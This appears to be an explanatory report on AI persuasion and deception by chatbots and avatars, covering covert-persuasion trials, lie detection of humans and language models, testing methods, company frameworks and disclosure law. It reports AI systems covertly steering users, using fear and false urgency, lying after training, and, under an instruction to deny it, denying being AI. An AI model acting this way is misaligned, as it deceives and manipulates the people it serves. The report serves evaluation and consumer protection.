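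The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points, compared with about one for the covert campaign.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten of the targeted users never saw the chatbot mention basic income, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to steer people towards economics. But even among users who received the arguments because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot's remarks naming basic income typically came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations.

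Users targeted by the covert campaign found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. If a company had its chatbot argue harder or more often, users would be more likely to notice.

The experiment probably understates what a determined company could do, because the researchers kept the chatbot restrained. On the other hand, they paid people to use it and picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. They are convincing on their main point, that we can't learn how often persuasive conversations happen from experiments that pay people to sit through them.

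The effects of persuasive conversations also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These are good reasons to doubt that a general-purpose assistant could quietly change a country's politics, but they apply much less to a sales avatar. A customer who calls an insurer has already raised the subject and expects to talk only about that. She also only has to be convinced when she signs, not ten months later. Similarly, the data analysts whose agent steered them towards particular methods had to choose a method to finish their task.

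A face might also increase an AI's influence by giving people a reason to keep talking to it. In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) asked 17 people who had close relationships with AI companions to imagine seeing them through special glasses. The interviews suggested that a visible body could make a companion feel more present and intimate, and could also make users more emotionally dependent on it. The study covered only imagined companions and did not measure how persuasive they would be.

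### Whether a face helps an AI deceive

An avatar could make an AI more persuasive without making its lies harder to detect. Suppose people follow an honest text chatbot's advice 50% of the time and a dishonest one's 30% of the time. If adding a face raises these figures to 60% and 40%, it helps the dishonest chatbot only as much as the honest one. If it raises them to 60% and 55%, people have also lost most of their ability to tell the two apart. Only the second result would support the protection argument.

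An experiment can distinguish these possibilities only if it varies both the AI's honesty and whether it has a face. The main experiments above vary only one. In the 2025 political study, one model was told to fabricate information, but it communicated only in text. The whale and its rivals all used the same set of facts.

Navajas Fernández and colleagues came closer by varying both the speaker's honesty and the face that viewers saw. But the speakers were human, and participants did not have to decide whether to buy anything from an AI that was free to choose its words, voice and face.

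## AI systems that judge whether people are honest

A customer talking to an avatar is often in front of a camera and microphone, so the software can analyse her face while she watches the avatar's. This is the other half of Rosenberg's asymmetry. He is mainly concerned with agents that estimate people's moods, but an agent that could tell when a customer was lying about her budget would have a further advantage.

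### Working out what people hide

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers 5,060 conversations in which a person either answered honestly or lied about a personal fact. Humans inferred the true fact 53% of the time, and the best frontier model about 57%. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, did so up to 74% of the time after fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose).

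These figures measure how often someone inferred a hidden fact, which is different from detecting a lie. Suppose a 50-year-old man says he has no children. A model might guess that he does because most men his age do, or because he complained about the price of flights in the school holidays. It could be right without considering whether he seemed honest. A listener may also be certain that a man is lying about his salary without knowing what he earns. The 74% therefore can't be compared directly with the 54% from lie-detection experiments.

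Even a weak ability to infer such facts could be worth money to a company that talks to thousands of customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent guesses a customer can afford more than she claims and holds out for a higher price. If the guess is right, the company gains £200. If it is wrong, she leaves and the company loses £250. On average, the company would lose about £12 per guess at 53% accuracy, but gain about £7 at 57% and £83 at 74%. The customer can't average over many guesses in this way, because she has to decide about one salesman. Legal limits on emotion recognition, covered in a later section, could restrict some of the methods.

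AI systems can also get people to reveal information. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes earlier AISI research in which 16,000 people played deduction games. Players had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI, and Gausen calls the systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets. The systems may have succeeded partly by passing as human, since players who didn't realise their partner was an AI had less reason to be careful. An avatar that customers know is artificial would lack that advantage.

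### Detecting lies from text

Software can detect written lies better than people can, at least when its developers train it on similar statements. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 768 people each wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. The researchers trained the language model BERT on most of the statements and tested it on the rest. It classified 66.9% correctly, while people judging such statements managed 46.5%. But it was biased towards labelling statements as lies, and recognised 81% of the lies but only 53% of the truths.

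The software may also have learned to detect something other than lying. Every participant wrote the true statement first, then made up a false one about another participant's activity. The software could have picked up signs that the writer was tired or unfamiliar with the activity, which wouldn't help it judge whether an insurance claim is honest.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that text-based detectors have achieved 60% to 90% accuracy but don't generalise well to other subjects. In one of the better results it cites, software that judged transcripts of interviews with unexpected questions was right 77% of the time, compared with 59% for experts and 55% for non-experts.

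General-purpose language models that haven't been trained on examples are no better than people at detecting deception. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 statements, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and denials of cheating. The models were right 54.6% of the time. When they could consult the main publications behind seven theories of deception before each judgment, they were right 54.5% of the time.

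The theories did change how often the models called statements honest. They called 88% of statements honest when given material on Levine's truth-default theory, but only 32% when given material on the verifiability approach, in which judges look for details that somebody could check. So a company could make such a tool call more or fewer statements honest by choosing what material to give it, without making it any better at telling lies from truths. The four models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so stronger models might do better.

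### Faces, voices and pupils

Video gives software more to measure, including things that people can't see. A camera can estimate someone's pulse from tiny changes in facial colour. But a fast pulse is a sign of arousal, and an honest customer may be nervous about spending £15,000.

Researchers now hold competitions to test whether lie detectors that use faces and voices work on unfamiliar recordings. In the first contest, in 2025, the system described in *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) scored 63% and 60% in the two stages. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the second contest, which 18 teams completed. The winning system scored 71%. It measured facial movements such as blinks and raised lip corners, turned the measurements into written descriptions, and gave these to a language model to interpret.

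The next two teams scored between 57% and 58%, and even those figures overstate how well their systems worked. The organisers also published F1 scores, which are low when a system overlooks one of the two categories. These two teams' F1 scores were so low that their systems must have missed about nine in ten or more of the clips in one category. The 71% is therefore a promising result from one team, but weak evidence of what an ordinary developer could achieve.

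The recordings that developers use for training help explain why their detectors fail elsewhere. One collection has 121 clips from real trials and uses the verdicts to determine who was lying, so an honest defendant who was wrongly convicted counts as a liar. It includes famous cases such as the trial of Jodi Arias, where a language model may reproduce the verdict from its training data instead of analyzing the clip. Another collection comes from a game on an American talk show. Of its 1,049 remarks, 82% are lies, so a system could be right 82% of the time by always answering "lie". *SVC 2025* (2025) points out that earlier researchers mostly developed and tested their systems within a single setting.

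The humanoid robot iCub has detected lies in a card game by measuring players' pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. Players described six cards to the robot and lied about one of them. The robot picked out the false description 88% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. In a second round, players lied whenever they liked, and the robot compared their pupil size during each description with their measurements from the first round. It was right 71% of the time but caught only 57% of the lies.

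Pupils were generally smaller in the second round, perhaps because players had got used to the game. Every lie one player told looked like the truth by the standard set in the first round. The method therefore became less reliable within minutes, even with the same person, robot and room. Players also wore eye-tracking glasses under steady artificial light, conditions a sales avatar would not have. They had to invent their lies on the spot, whereas a customer who has rehearsed a false story may not need to think hard.

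People seem to behave much the same when they lie to a robot as when they lie to a person. Aroyo, Tonelli and colleagues (2019), in *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?*, compared the two and found strong similarities in eye movements, response times and fluency, so a robot could probably use what researchers learn from human interviews. Pasquali, Gaggero and colleagues (2021), in *Human vs Robot Lie Detector*, suggest that people and robots could work as a team. They showed people 20 videos of players talking to the robot iCub. The viewers were right 53.9% of the time, but did better on the videos that the robot had got wrong.

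### What people do with a machine's verdict

The same technology could in principle protect customers. An app might listen to a salesman and warn that he is probably lying. For this to work, people would have to make good use of the warning.

Loconte and colleagues tested how people use such verdicts and measured the results by the area under the curve, or AUC. If a judge gives every statement an honesty score, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen truth scores higher than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff. Like d′, AUC doesn't depend on how suspicious the judge is. The ordinary human d′ of 0.20 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56.

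In one experiment, 373 people each read ten statements about events such as operations and car accidents, together with verdicts from what they believed was an AI lie detector. The researchers, who knew which statements were true, made up the verdicts so that they were right either 89% or 54% of the time. Participants then scored the statements themselves.

| | AUC of the AI alone | AUC of people who saw its verdicts |
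|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Inaccurate AI | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People with the accurate AI did far better than unaided judges usually do, but they would have done even better by copying its answers. Their mistakes came mostly from rejecting its accusations. On a 100-point scale, they moved the AI's verdicts of "deceptive" an average of 17 points towards honesty, but its verdicts of "truthful" only 3 points the other way. They also made the largest adjustments to the accusations that the AI seemed most confident about.

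The scale partly explains that last finding. If the AI gives a statement the lowest possible honesty score, anyone who disagrees can only raise it, and has plenty of room to do so. The AI's apparent confidence was also random, so a confident accusation was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. But neither point explains the drop from 0.90 to 0.76. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to change its scores more, which fits the earlier evidence that people overrate this ability.

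People who choose to see a machine's verdict follow its accusations more often than people who are shown it without asking. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, 2,040 people each judged one of the statements about weekend plans, with a bonus for being right. Participants without the software called only 19% of statements lies, although they knew that half were. Those who saw the software's verdict without asking for it followed 40% of its accusations. Others could buy the verdict for 5 pence. A third of them did, and they followed 85% of its accusations.

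Someone who installs a lie-detecting app is more like the people who paid. Believing too many accusations may be a bigger danger for her than believing too few.

### An accurate detector among mostly honest people

How much a warning is worth depends on how common lies are. Imagine a detector that catches 85% of lies and correctly clears 85% of truths. It would be better than any of the systems above has proved to be with unfamiliar people. Now suppose that 5% of the statements it hears are lies. Out of 2,000 statements:

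| | Flagged as lies | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Truths | 285 | 1,615 | 1,900 |
| Total | 370 | 1,630 | 2,000 |

Only 85 of the 370 accusations, or 23%, are right. For half of them to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one truth in 20 while still catching 85% of the lies. Von Schenk and colleagues' software flagged nearly half of the truths, and if its error rates stayed the same, only about 8% of its accusations would be right.

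Hearing the same salesman several times would help only if the detector's mistakes were unrelated. In that case, if he either lied both times or told the truth both times, the chance that he was lying would rise to 63% after two flags in a row. But a detector that relies on manner might flag an honest man with a shifty manner every time he speaks.

The detector would still help a buyer decide what to check. If she looked up only the 370 flagged claims, she would find 85 of the 100 lies with less than a fifth of the work of checking every claim. But she would have to treat a flag as a reason to ask for the service record, not as proof that the salesman was lying.

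### If the speaker is an AI

An avatar's pupils and blinks are graphics, so software that checks them for signs of human effort or nervousness would be analysing the avatar's design. A detector trained on human lies may also fail on an AI's wording, just as one trained on courtroom clips may fail on a game show. Developers would need examples of lies by AI systems, ideally by the same system the detector will judge. The formula that identified the deceptive chatbot in three-quarters of the festival games relied on hundreds of earlier games with that chatbot.

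Researchers with access to an AI system can also examine its internal workings, which they can't do with a human salesperson. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors for language models. One reads the model's written reasoning, another uses the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and two use its internal activity. Among models prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones.

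They then tested the detectors on models that had learned in training to lie about something they "believed", in the sense that their written reasoning relied on it. Every detector based on word probabilities or internal activity did much worse. The detector that read the reasoning was still right 82% of the time, averaged over lies and truths, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. In any case, a customer talking to a company's avatar usually can't see its internal activity or full reasoning.

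People might accept an accusation of lying more readily if it were made against an AI. Loconte and colleagues think their participants resisted accusations partly because calling someone a liar has social consequences. Calling an avatar a liar has very few. Nobody in their experiment judged an AI's statements, so this prediction is a guess.

A warning would also be harder to interpret, because the company controls how often it lies. If it raised the share of lies from 5% to 50%, the imaginary detector's accusations would be right 85% of the time instead of 23%. A customer who sees one warning can't tell which rate applies. But the detector would flag about 50% of statements instead of 19%, so a consumer group that collected results from thousands of customers could notice the change.

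## How to test an embodied AI for manipulation

A test group's trust in an avatar, their complaints about it and reviewers' judgements of its sincerity are all weak evidence of whether it will manipulate customers. In the shopping experiment described earlier, most people found the agent helpful even when it was steering them towards a harmful product.

A better test measures what people believe and choose after talking to the AI, and compares the results with those of a control group. Suppose 40% of customers buy an insurer's premium policy after talking to its avatar. The avatar could have manipulated them, or the policy could be popular. If only 25% of similar customers buy it after a neutral conversation, the avatar's sales goal accounts for the other 15 points. Some of those 15 points may come from honest argument, so a good test also needs a group of customers who talk to an honest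 salesman.

### Five methods, from cheap to expensive

Gausen lists five ways to evaluate an AI system's influence on people, roughly in order of cost:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | Requests to influence somebody | How often the model complies | Whether its attempts would work |
| Simulated users | Conversations with a model that plays a person | How often the model uses manipulative tactics or gets its way | How real people respond |
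| Red-teaming | Experts who try to make the model misbehave | Examples of bad behaviour | How common it is in ordinary use |
| Usage monitoring | Logs of real conversations | What the model and its users do | What the users would have done otherwise |
| Randomised trial | People assigned by chance to different versions | Changes in beliefs and choices | Effects on groups, or over longer periods than the trial |

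Refusal benchmarks work best for requests that a model should always turn down. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. But an ordinary request, such as an insurer's request to sell more policies, gives a model no reason to refuse. The model may still mislead customers while carrying it out.

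Tests with simulated users are cheap enough to repeat for every new model. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) used language models to play both the assistants, some of them malicious, and the people they advised. An automated detector that answered yes or no missed 73% of the malicious assistants, though it almost never flagged a benign one. When it gave a score from 0 to 10 instead, it missed only 20%. The researchers used the cutoff that worked best, so 20% is probably too low.

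Red-teaming and other outside testing tend to find blatant manipulation. External testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports a low rate of "overtly harmful" responses. The agent that steered data analysts towards a randomly chosen method would probably have passed such a test, because it had instructions to argue honestly.

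Unlike the cheaper methods, usage monitoring covers real customers spending real money. But it finds harm only after it has happened, and the company owns the logs. A text log of a video call also leaves out the avatar's face. A company could learn much more from monitoring by randomly giving some customers an avatar and others a text chatbot, then comparing how many in each group cancel their policies a month later.

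Gausen considers randomised trials the gold standard, because influence depends on the person, the setting and the length of contact as well as on the model. The most thorough example is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro or turned over cards with arguments for one side. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could back it with bonus money.

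The researchers gave two versions of the model the same covert goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and told the other not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, the first version used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Yet on most measures the two changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with smaller changes.

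The cheaper methods mostly count suspicious behaviour in transcripts. This is a serious weakness, because a model that uses fewer manipulative tactics may be no less effective at influencing people. The model also used more of these tactics with simulated users than with real people, so the simulated users were imperfect stand-ins.

Results from one setting may not apply to another. The model influenced people most on investments and least on supplements, and people in India differed from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. An avatar that passes a trial selling insurance in Britain could still be dangerous when giving health advice in India.

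### A trial of one model in four forms

Akbulut and colleagues tested only text. To learn what a voice, face or body adds, researchers could run a trial like the following, in which an AI agent sells insurance.

1. Invent two policies that look equally good in the brochure. One of them rejects far more claims, which the agent knows and the participant doesn't. Participants can look up the rejection rates, but this takes a few minutes. They earn a bonus for choosing well.

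2. Run the same model as a text chatbot, a voice, an avatar and a physical robot. Limit all four to the same list of claims, so that the comparison doesn't mix up the face with the amount of information. A second version without this limit would show what customers would actually face.

3. Randomly assign each participant to an honest agent, which recommends the better policy, or a deceptive one, which recommends the worse policy and lies about its record. A third group talks to an agent that describes both policies without recommending either, and a fourth only reads the brochure.

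4. Use at least ten faces and voices, and have each of them work for both the honest and the deceptive agent. Senders differ greatly in demeanor, so a trial with a single face might mostly measure how trustworthy that face looks. The ten should include whichever face the company plans to use.

5. Give each participant ten conversations over a month, on different purchases. In the deceptive group, the agent lies in only one of them, at a randomly chosen point after the first few. Lies are then about as rare as in ordinary life, and the agent has had time to earn some trust.

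6. Record which policy people choose, what they believe about it and whether they looked up the rejection rates. Only then ask if anything bothered them, and last of all whether the agent was honest. Asking about honesty earlier would make them suspicious.

7. Contact everyone again a month later, then explain the deception.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) shows why the neutral agent in the third step matters. In this trial of spoken conversations, people rated whether something had gone "too far" or "not far enough" on an 11-point scale. Compared with people who had no conversation, those whose AI argued for "not far enough" moved 0.96 points towards that view, and those whose AI argued for "too far" moved 0.38 points towards that one. But people who talked to an AI that took no side also moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Compared with them, the "not far enough" argument shifted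 opinion by 0.59 points and the "too far" argument by 0.75, so "too far" was the more persuasive argument by this measure.

Testing people over repeated sessions can reveal effects that a single session would miss. Gausen describes a month-long trial in which 3,500 people talked with AI systems that differed in how much they behaved like a companion. Over time, people sought the systems' company more but enjoyed it less. They became most attached to systems that behaved moderately like a companion, so testing just the extremes would have been misleading.

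The follow-up is necessary because persuasion fades at very different rates. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. When OpenAI tested the same model's voice on people's party preferences, almost none of the effect remained after a week. For a sale, the later measurement matters mainly if the customer can still cancel.

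Researchers should score the final question as d′. Suppose 30% of people who met the deceptive avatar call it dishonest, and 20% say the same of the honest one. Then:

d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.20) = −0.52 − (−0.84) = 0.32

The choices matter more than this score because they show whether a face makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. The trial would also show whether a friendly face makes people less likely to look up the rejection rates. A drop in checking would be more worrying than a small fall in d′, because checking is one of the few defences that work well.

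### How many people the trial needs

Small trials can easily miss effects that would matter to a company with millions of customers. Suppose 50% of people follow the advice of a chatbot and 55% follow the advice of an avatar. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that is, which researchers call 80% power. So:

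n = 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

That is enough to learn whether the avatar persuades more people, but not whether it helps deception in particular. To test that, researchers have to measure the gap in persuasion rates between honest and deceptive chatbots, then compare it with the same gap for avatars. This comparison includes random error from four proportions instead of two, so detecting a five-point difference between the gaps takes about 3,100 people per group. Four forms and two kinds of agent make eight groups, or roughly 25,000 people, not counting dropouts or the neutral and brochure groups.

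Detecting a drop in d′ also requires large groups, because people are only slightly better than chance to begin with. With 3,100 people per group, the d′ of 0.32 above would have a margin of error of about 0.07. With 100 per group, the margin would be about 0.38, which is too large to distinguish ordinary human performance from guessing.

Robot time is the main limit on the study's size. Even if each participant met the robot only once for half an hour, testing 6,200 people would take one robot over a year at eight hours a day. It would be more sensible to look for a 15-point difference in the robot groups, which takes about 350 people in each group and about nine working weeks.

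Published trials with voices have been much smaller. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that a language model changed people's minds when they talked with it aloud, but only 24 people took part in the spoken version. They also saw a transcript as they talked, so the trial partly tested text.

### What companies and regulators test in late 2026

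Google has the most developed approach of any large AI company. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets what Google calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google must then show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model.

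Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for such a model, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to have defences. That reasoning seems reasonable for propaganda campaigns that journalists can expose, but is less convincing for influence that people don't notice.

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro against the threshold in a trial where 421 people talked to a model instructed to persuade them and 189 read flashcards. The model influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, and Google concluded that it was well below the threshold. By the formula above, adjusted for unequal groups, a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. That may be adequate for a threshold about severe harm, but the trial would miss many effects that matter in sales.

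OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside its main system for managing severe risks. It would rely instead on its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. *Fortune* reported in its headline that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk".

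Harmful manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework has detailed risk levels for cyberattacks and weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing models beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on fake accounts and distribution as much as on the model. But a sales avatar needs neither, and because its influence happens within a conversation, a trial can measure it.

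Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, vary a good deal in how they treat manipulation. The seven safety points at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover topics such as cyberattacks, jailbreaks and alignment, but not persuading users. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the test for manipulation is a word game between two models. One model has 15 turns to get the other to say a codeword, without saying it first or letting the other guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a weaker model, and xAI concluded that it posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. The game is weak evidence for that conclusion, because AI persuades people largely by giving them a lot of information, which is a different skill from tricking a chatbot into saying a word.

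The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess. The commitments in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* include evaluating models, monitoring them after release and sending a report to the EU's AI Office before putting them on the market. The commitments don't require a trial with people, and they apply to the company that makes the model, though another company may add the face, the voice and the instruction to sell.

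OpenAI has tested how much an AI voice changes people's opinions. In research for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 3,800 people either heard a recording of the AI or a person, or had a conversation with one of them. The AI's recordings had 78% of the effect of human ones on people's opinions, and its conversations had 65%. Google's trials and xAI's game used only text, and none of these company tests used an avatar. Google's published manipulation trials did not cover the face and voice of its Live Avatar.

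### Deceiving people to study deception

The trial above involves lying to volunteers, which needs justification. They can't fully consent, because a consent form that explained the deception would make them suspicious and spoil the result. Some may also leave with a false belief or feel foolish.

Akbulut and colleagues dealt with this mainly by inventing the investment funds, the supplements and the charities people thought they were donating to. Participants could not leave the browser window, which stopped them from looking the charities up. At the end they watched a video explaining the deception and had to take a quiz to show they had understood it. An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

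Using invented products makes the lies fairly harmless. Believing that a fictional insurer pays its claims does little harm, but a false claim about a real medicine could do a lot, so a trial should never use one. Participants can also agree in advance that the researchers may withhold some information until the end, and can withdraw their data once they learn what was withheld.

Researchers can't measure how long a deception's effect lasts if they explain it immediately, but waiting until the month-long follow-up leaves people believing something false in the meantime. Waiting seems acceptable when the belief concerns an invented policy that nobody can buy. Researchers should still ask about the belief again after explaining the deception, since the explanation may not remove it completely.

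Testing is harder with vulnerable people. Those with dementia or severe loneliness may be most at risk from a manipulative companion, but researchers also have the least right to deceive them. Researchers can partly solve this by comparing honest versions of a product, such as one with a warm avatar and one with a plain avatar, and measuring how much each affects what people spend. This can show whether the warm avatar influences people more, but not whether it helps an agent lie.

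The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't justify causing real harm in an experiment. Researchers have to measure small losses of bonus money instead, and infer from those whether a technique is likely to cause significant harm.

The strongest reply to the ethical objection is that untested avatars will talk to customers anyway. If a product manipulates people, researchers can expose a few thousand of them to a harmless version in a trial and then tell them the truth. Releasing it untested could expose millions to harmful manipulation with no explanation afterwards. This doesn't excuse careless experiments, but avoiding trials altogether also harms people.

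Cost is a more practical objection. Paying 25,000 people £30 each for ten short conversations would cost £750,000, which is a lot for a university but not for a company that plans to put an avatar in front of millions of customers. The company might also replace the model before the results were ready. A study of this size is feasible, though, as Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study was about three times as large.

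Companies could run the cheap tests for every update, and run a trial with people only when they add a face, enter a new market or switch to a much more capable model. If the trial compared only two versions, text and an avatar, it would need half as many participants. Regulators could also ask several companies to share a trial, with the same invented products and the same control group, so customers could compare the results.

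## What disclosure tells people and how it changes their response

Trials can show a regulator that an avatar manipulates people, but they don't help a customer who is already on a call with it. The simplest way to help her is to tell her what she can't work out for herself. If an insurer's avatar rings her about a new policy, four facts would be useful:

| What she could be told | Why she needs to be told |
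|---|---|
| The caller is an AI system | People can still often tell from a voice or face, but this will get harder as the software improves |
| It works for the insurer, which earns more from one of the policies | Incentives are among the best clues to a lie, and a face doesn't show them |
| It estimates her mood and budget from her face, voice and records | She can't see what the software measures |
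| It is trying to change her mind at this moment | People seldom suspect influence, even when it works on them |

Only the first of these, identity disclosure, is about telling a machine from a person. She would want to know the other three about a human salesman too.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required identity disclosure since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that market an AI system under their own name, must design it so that people learn by the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

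The duty covers voice assistants, avatars, humanoid robots and robotic pets. A voice agent should say in words that it is an AI. A distinctive tone is not enough on its own, nor is a line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or the word "assistant". One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled, as with insurance and financial advice, or to become attached, as with AI companions. A system must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

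Under Article 50, providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with AI if that is already obvious, but the Commission wants to limit this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt". An oven that answers questions about cooking times probably qualifies, but a realistic robotic pet doesn't. A robot's nature is more obvious if its machinery is visible and less obvious if its voice sounds human. Article 50 doesn't address cases where people think they are dealing with a machine while a human is guiding it, as a visitor could when an expert is guiding 1X's NEO.

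The EU's rules on the other three facts are weaker. According to the Commission, AI agents must disclose on whose behalf they act. The customer therefore learns that the avatar works for the insurer, but not that the insurer earns more from one policy. Consumer law also prohibits misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics, whether a person or a machine makes them.

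Companies that use emotion recognition must tell people that it is operating. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A company must therefore notify a customer if its avatar or robot infers from her voice whether she intends to buy, but not if its chatbot infers the same thing from her typed words. The company doesn't have to tell her what the software concluded about her. Article 50 also doesn't require companies to disclose when their agents are trying to influence someone.

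A company must also label an artificial face if it is a deepfake, meaning AI-made content that resembles a real person and could pass as authentic. Providers must put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio and video. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a deadline of 2 December for providers with systems already on the market. Unrecorded live content may be exempt if marking isn't feasible and viewers know the content is artificial.

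Article 5 of the Act goes further and bans some practices. Two of the bans are relevant here, and both have applied since February 2025. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whether the system uses text, a voice, a face or a body. A technique is illegal only if it materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An avatar that persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings would presumably meet this test. An avatar that sells thousands of people a policy that costs £30 more than the one they need might not, even if the company makes more money that way.

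The other ban covers emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use a training avatar that infers boredom from employees' faces. A shop may use an avatar that infers boredom from customers' faces if it tells them and meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about the fact that it's artificial in order to deceive them about the content of a communication, if the purpose is to sell them something or influence their vote. Clear disclosure protects a company from liability under this law. Because the law defines bots as automated online accounts, it can apply to a voice or avatar on a website or in an app, but it probably doesn't cover a robot in a shop and may not cover an ordinary phone call.

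California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As passed, it covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. If a reasonable person could take the companion for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is an AI. The operator must also remind users it knows to be minors at least every three hours. The definition isn't limited to text, so it can include a companion with a voice or an avatar, and perhaps one with a robot body. But the law exempts simple voice-controlled speakers and bots used only for customer service, so the insurer's avatar would fall outside it.

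### When people ask whether they are talking to an AI

*REALITYTEST* (2026) surveyed 503 British adults, and 63% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, usually in customer service. The researchers then showed 784 people in 49 countries imaginary conversations, either written or spoken, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI.

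Only 31% of the replies asked directly about the partner's identity. Another 18% asked about the partner's life, for example whether they were married, and 11% set a task that might expose a machine, such as joining a video call. In 37% of the replies, people didn't explicitly test the partner's identity. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question might offend a real match.

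The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The models had no instructions about disclosure. The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. Disclosure was also less common in scam-like scenarios, where people need it more, than in customer service.

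They then took the three best models of each kind and added the instruction "Never say you are AI." Disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from close to 90%, when it had no role to play, to less than 5%.

Asking is therefore poor protection. If 31% of people ask directly and the best text model gives 92% of them a straight answer, about 29% learn the truth. With the worst text model, about 2% do. These estimates leave out indirect questions, some of which would also work. But the researchers had told participants to find out what they were talking to, and most customers wouldn't think to ask.

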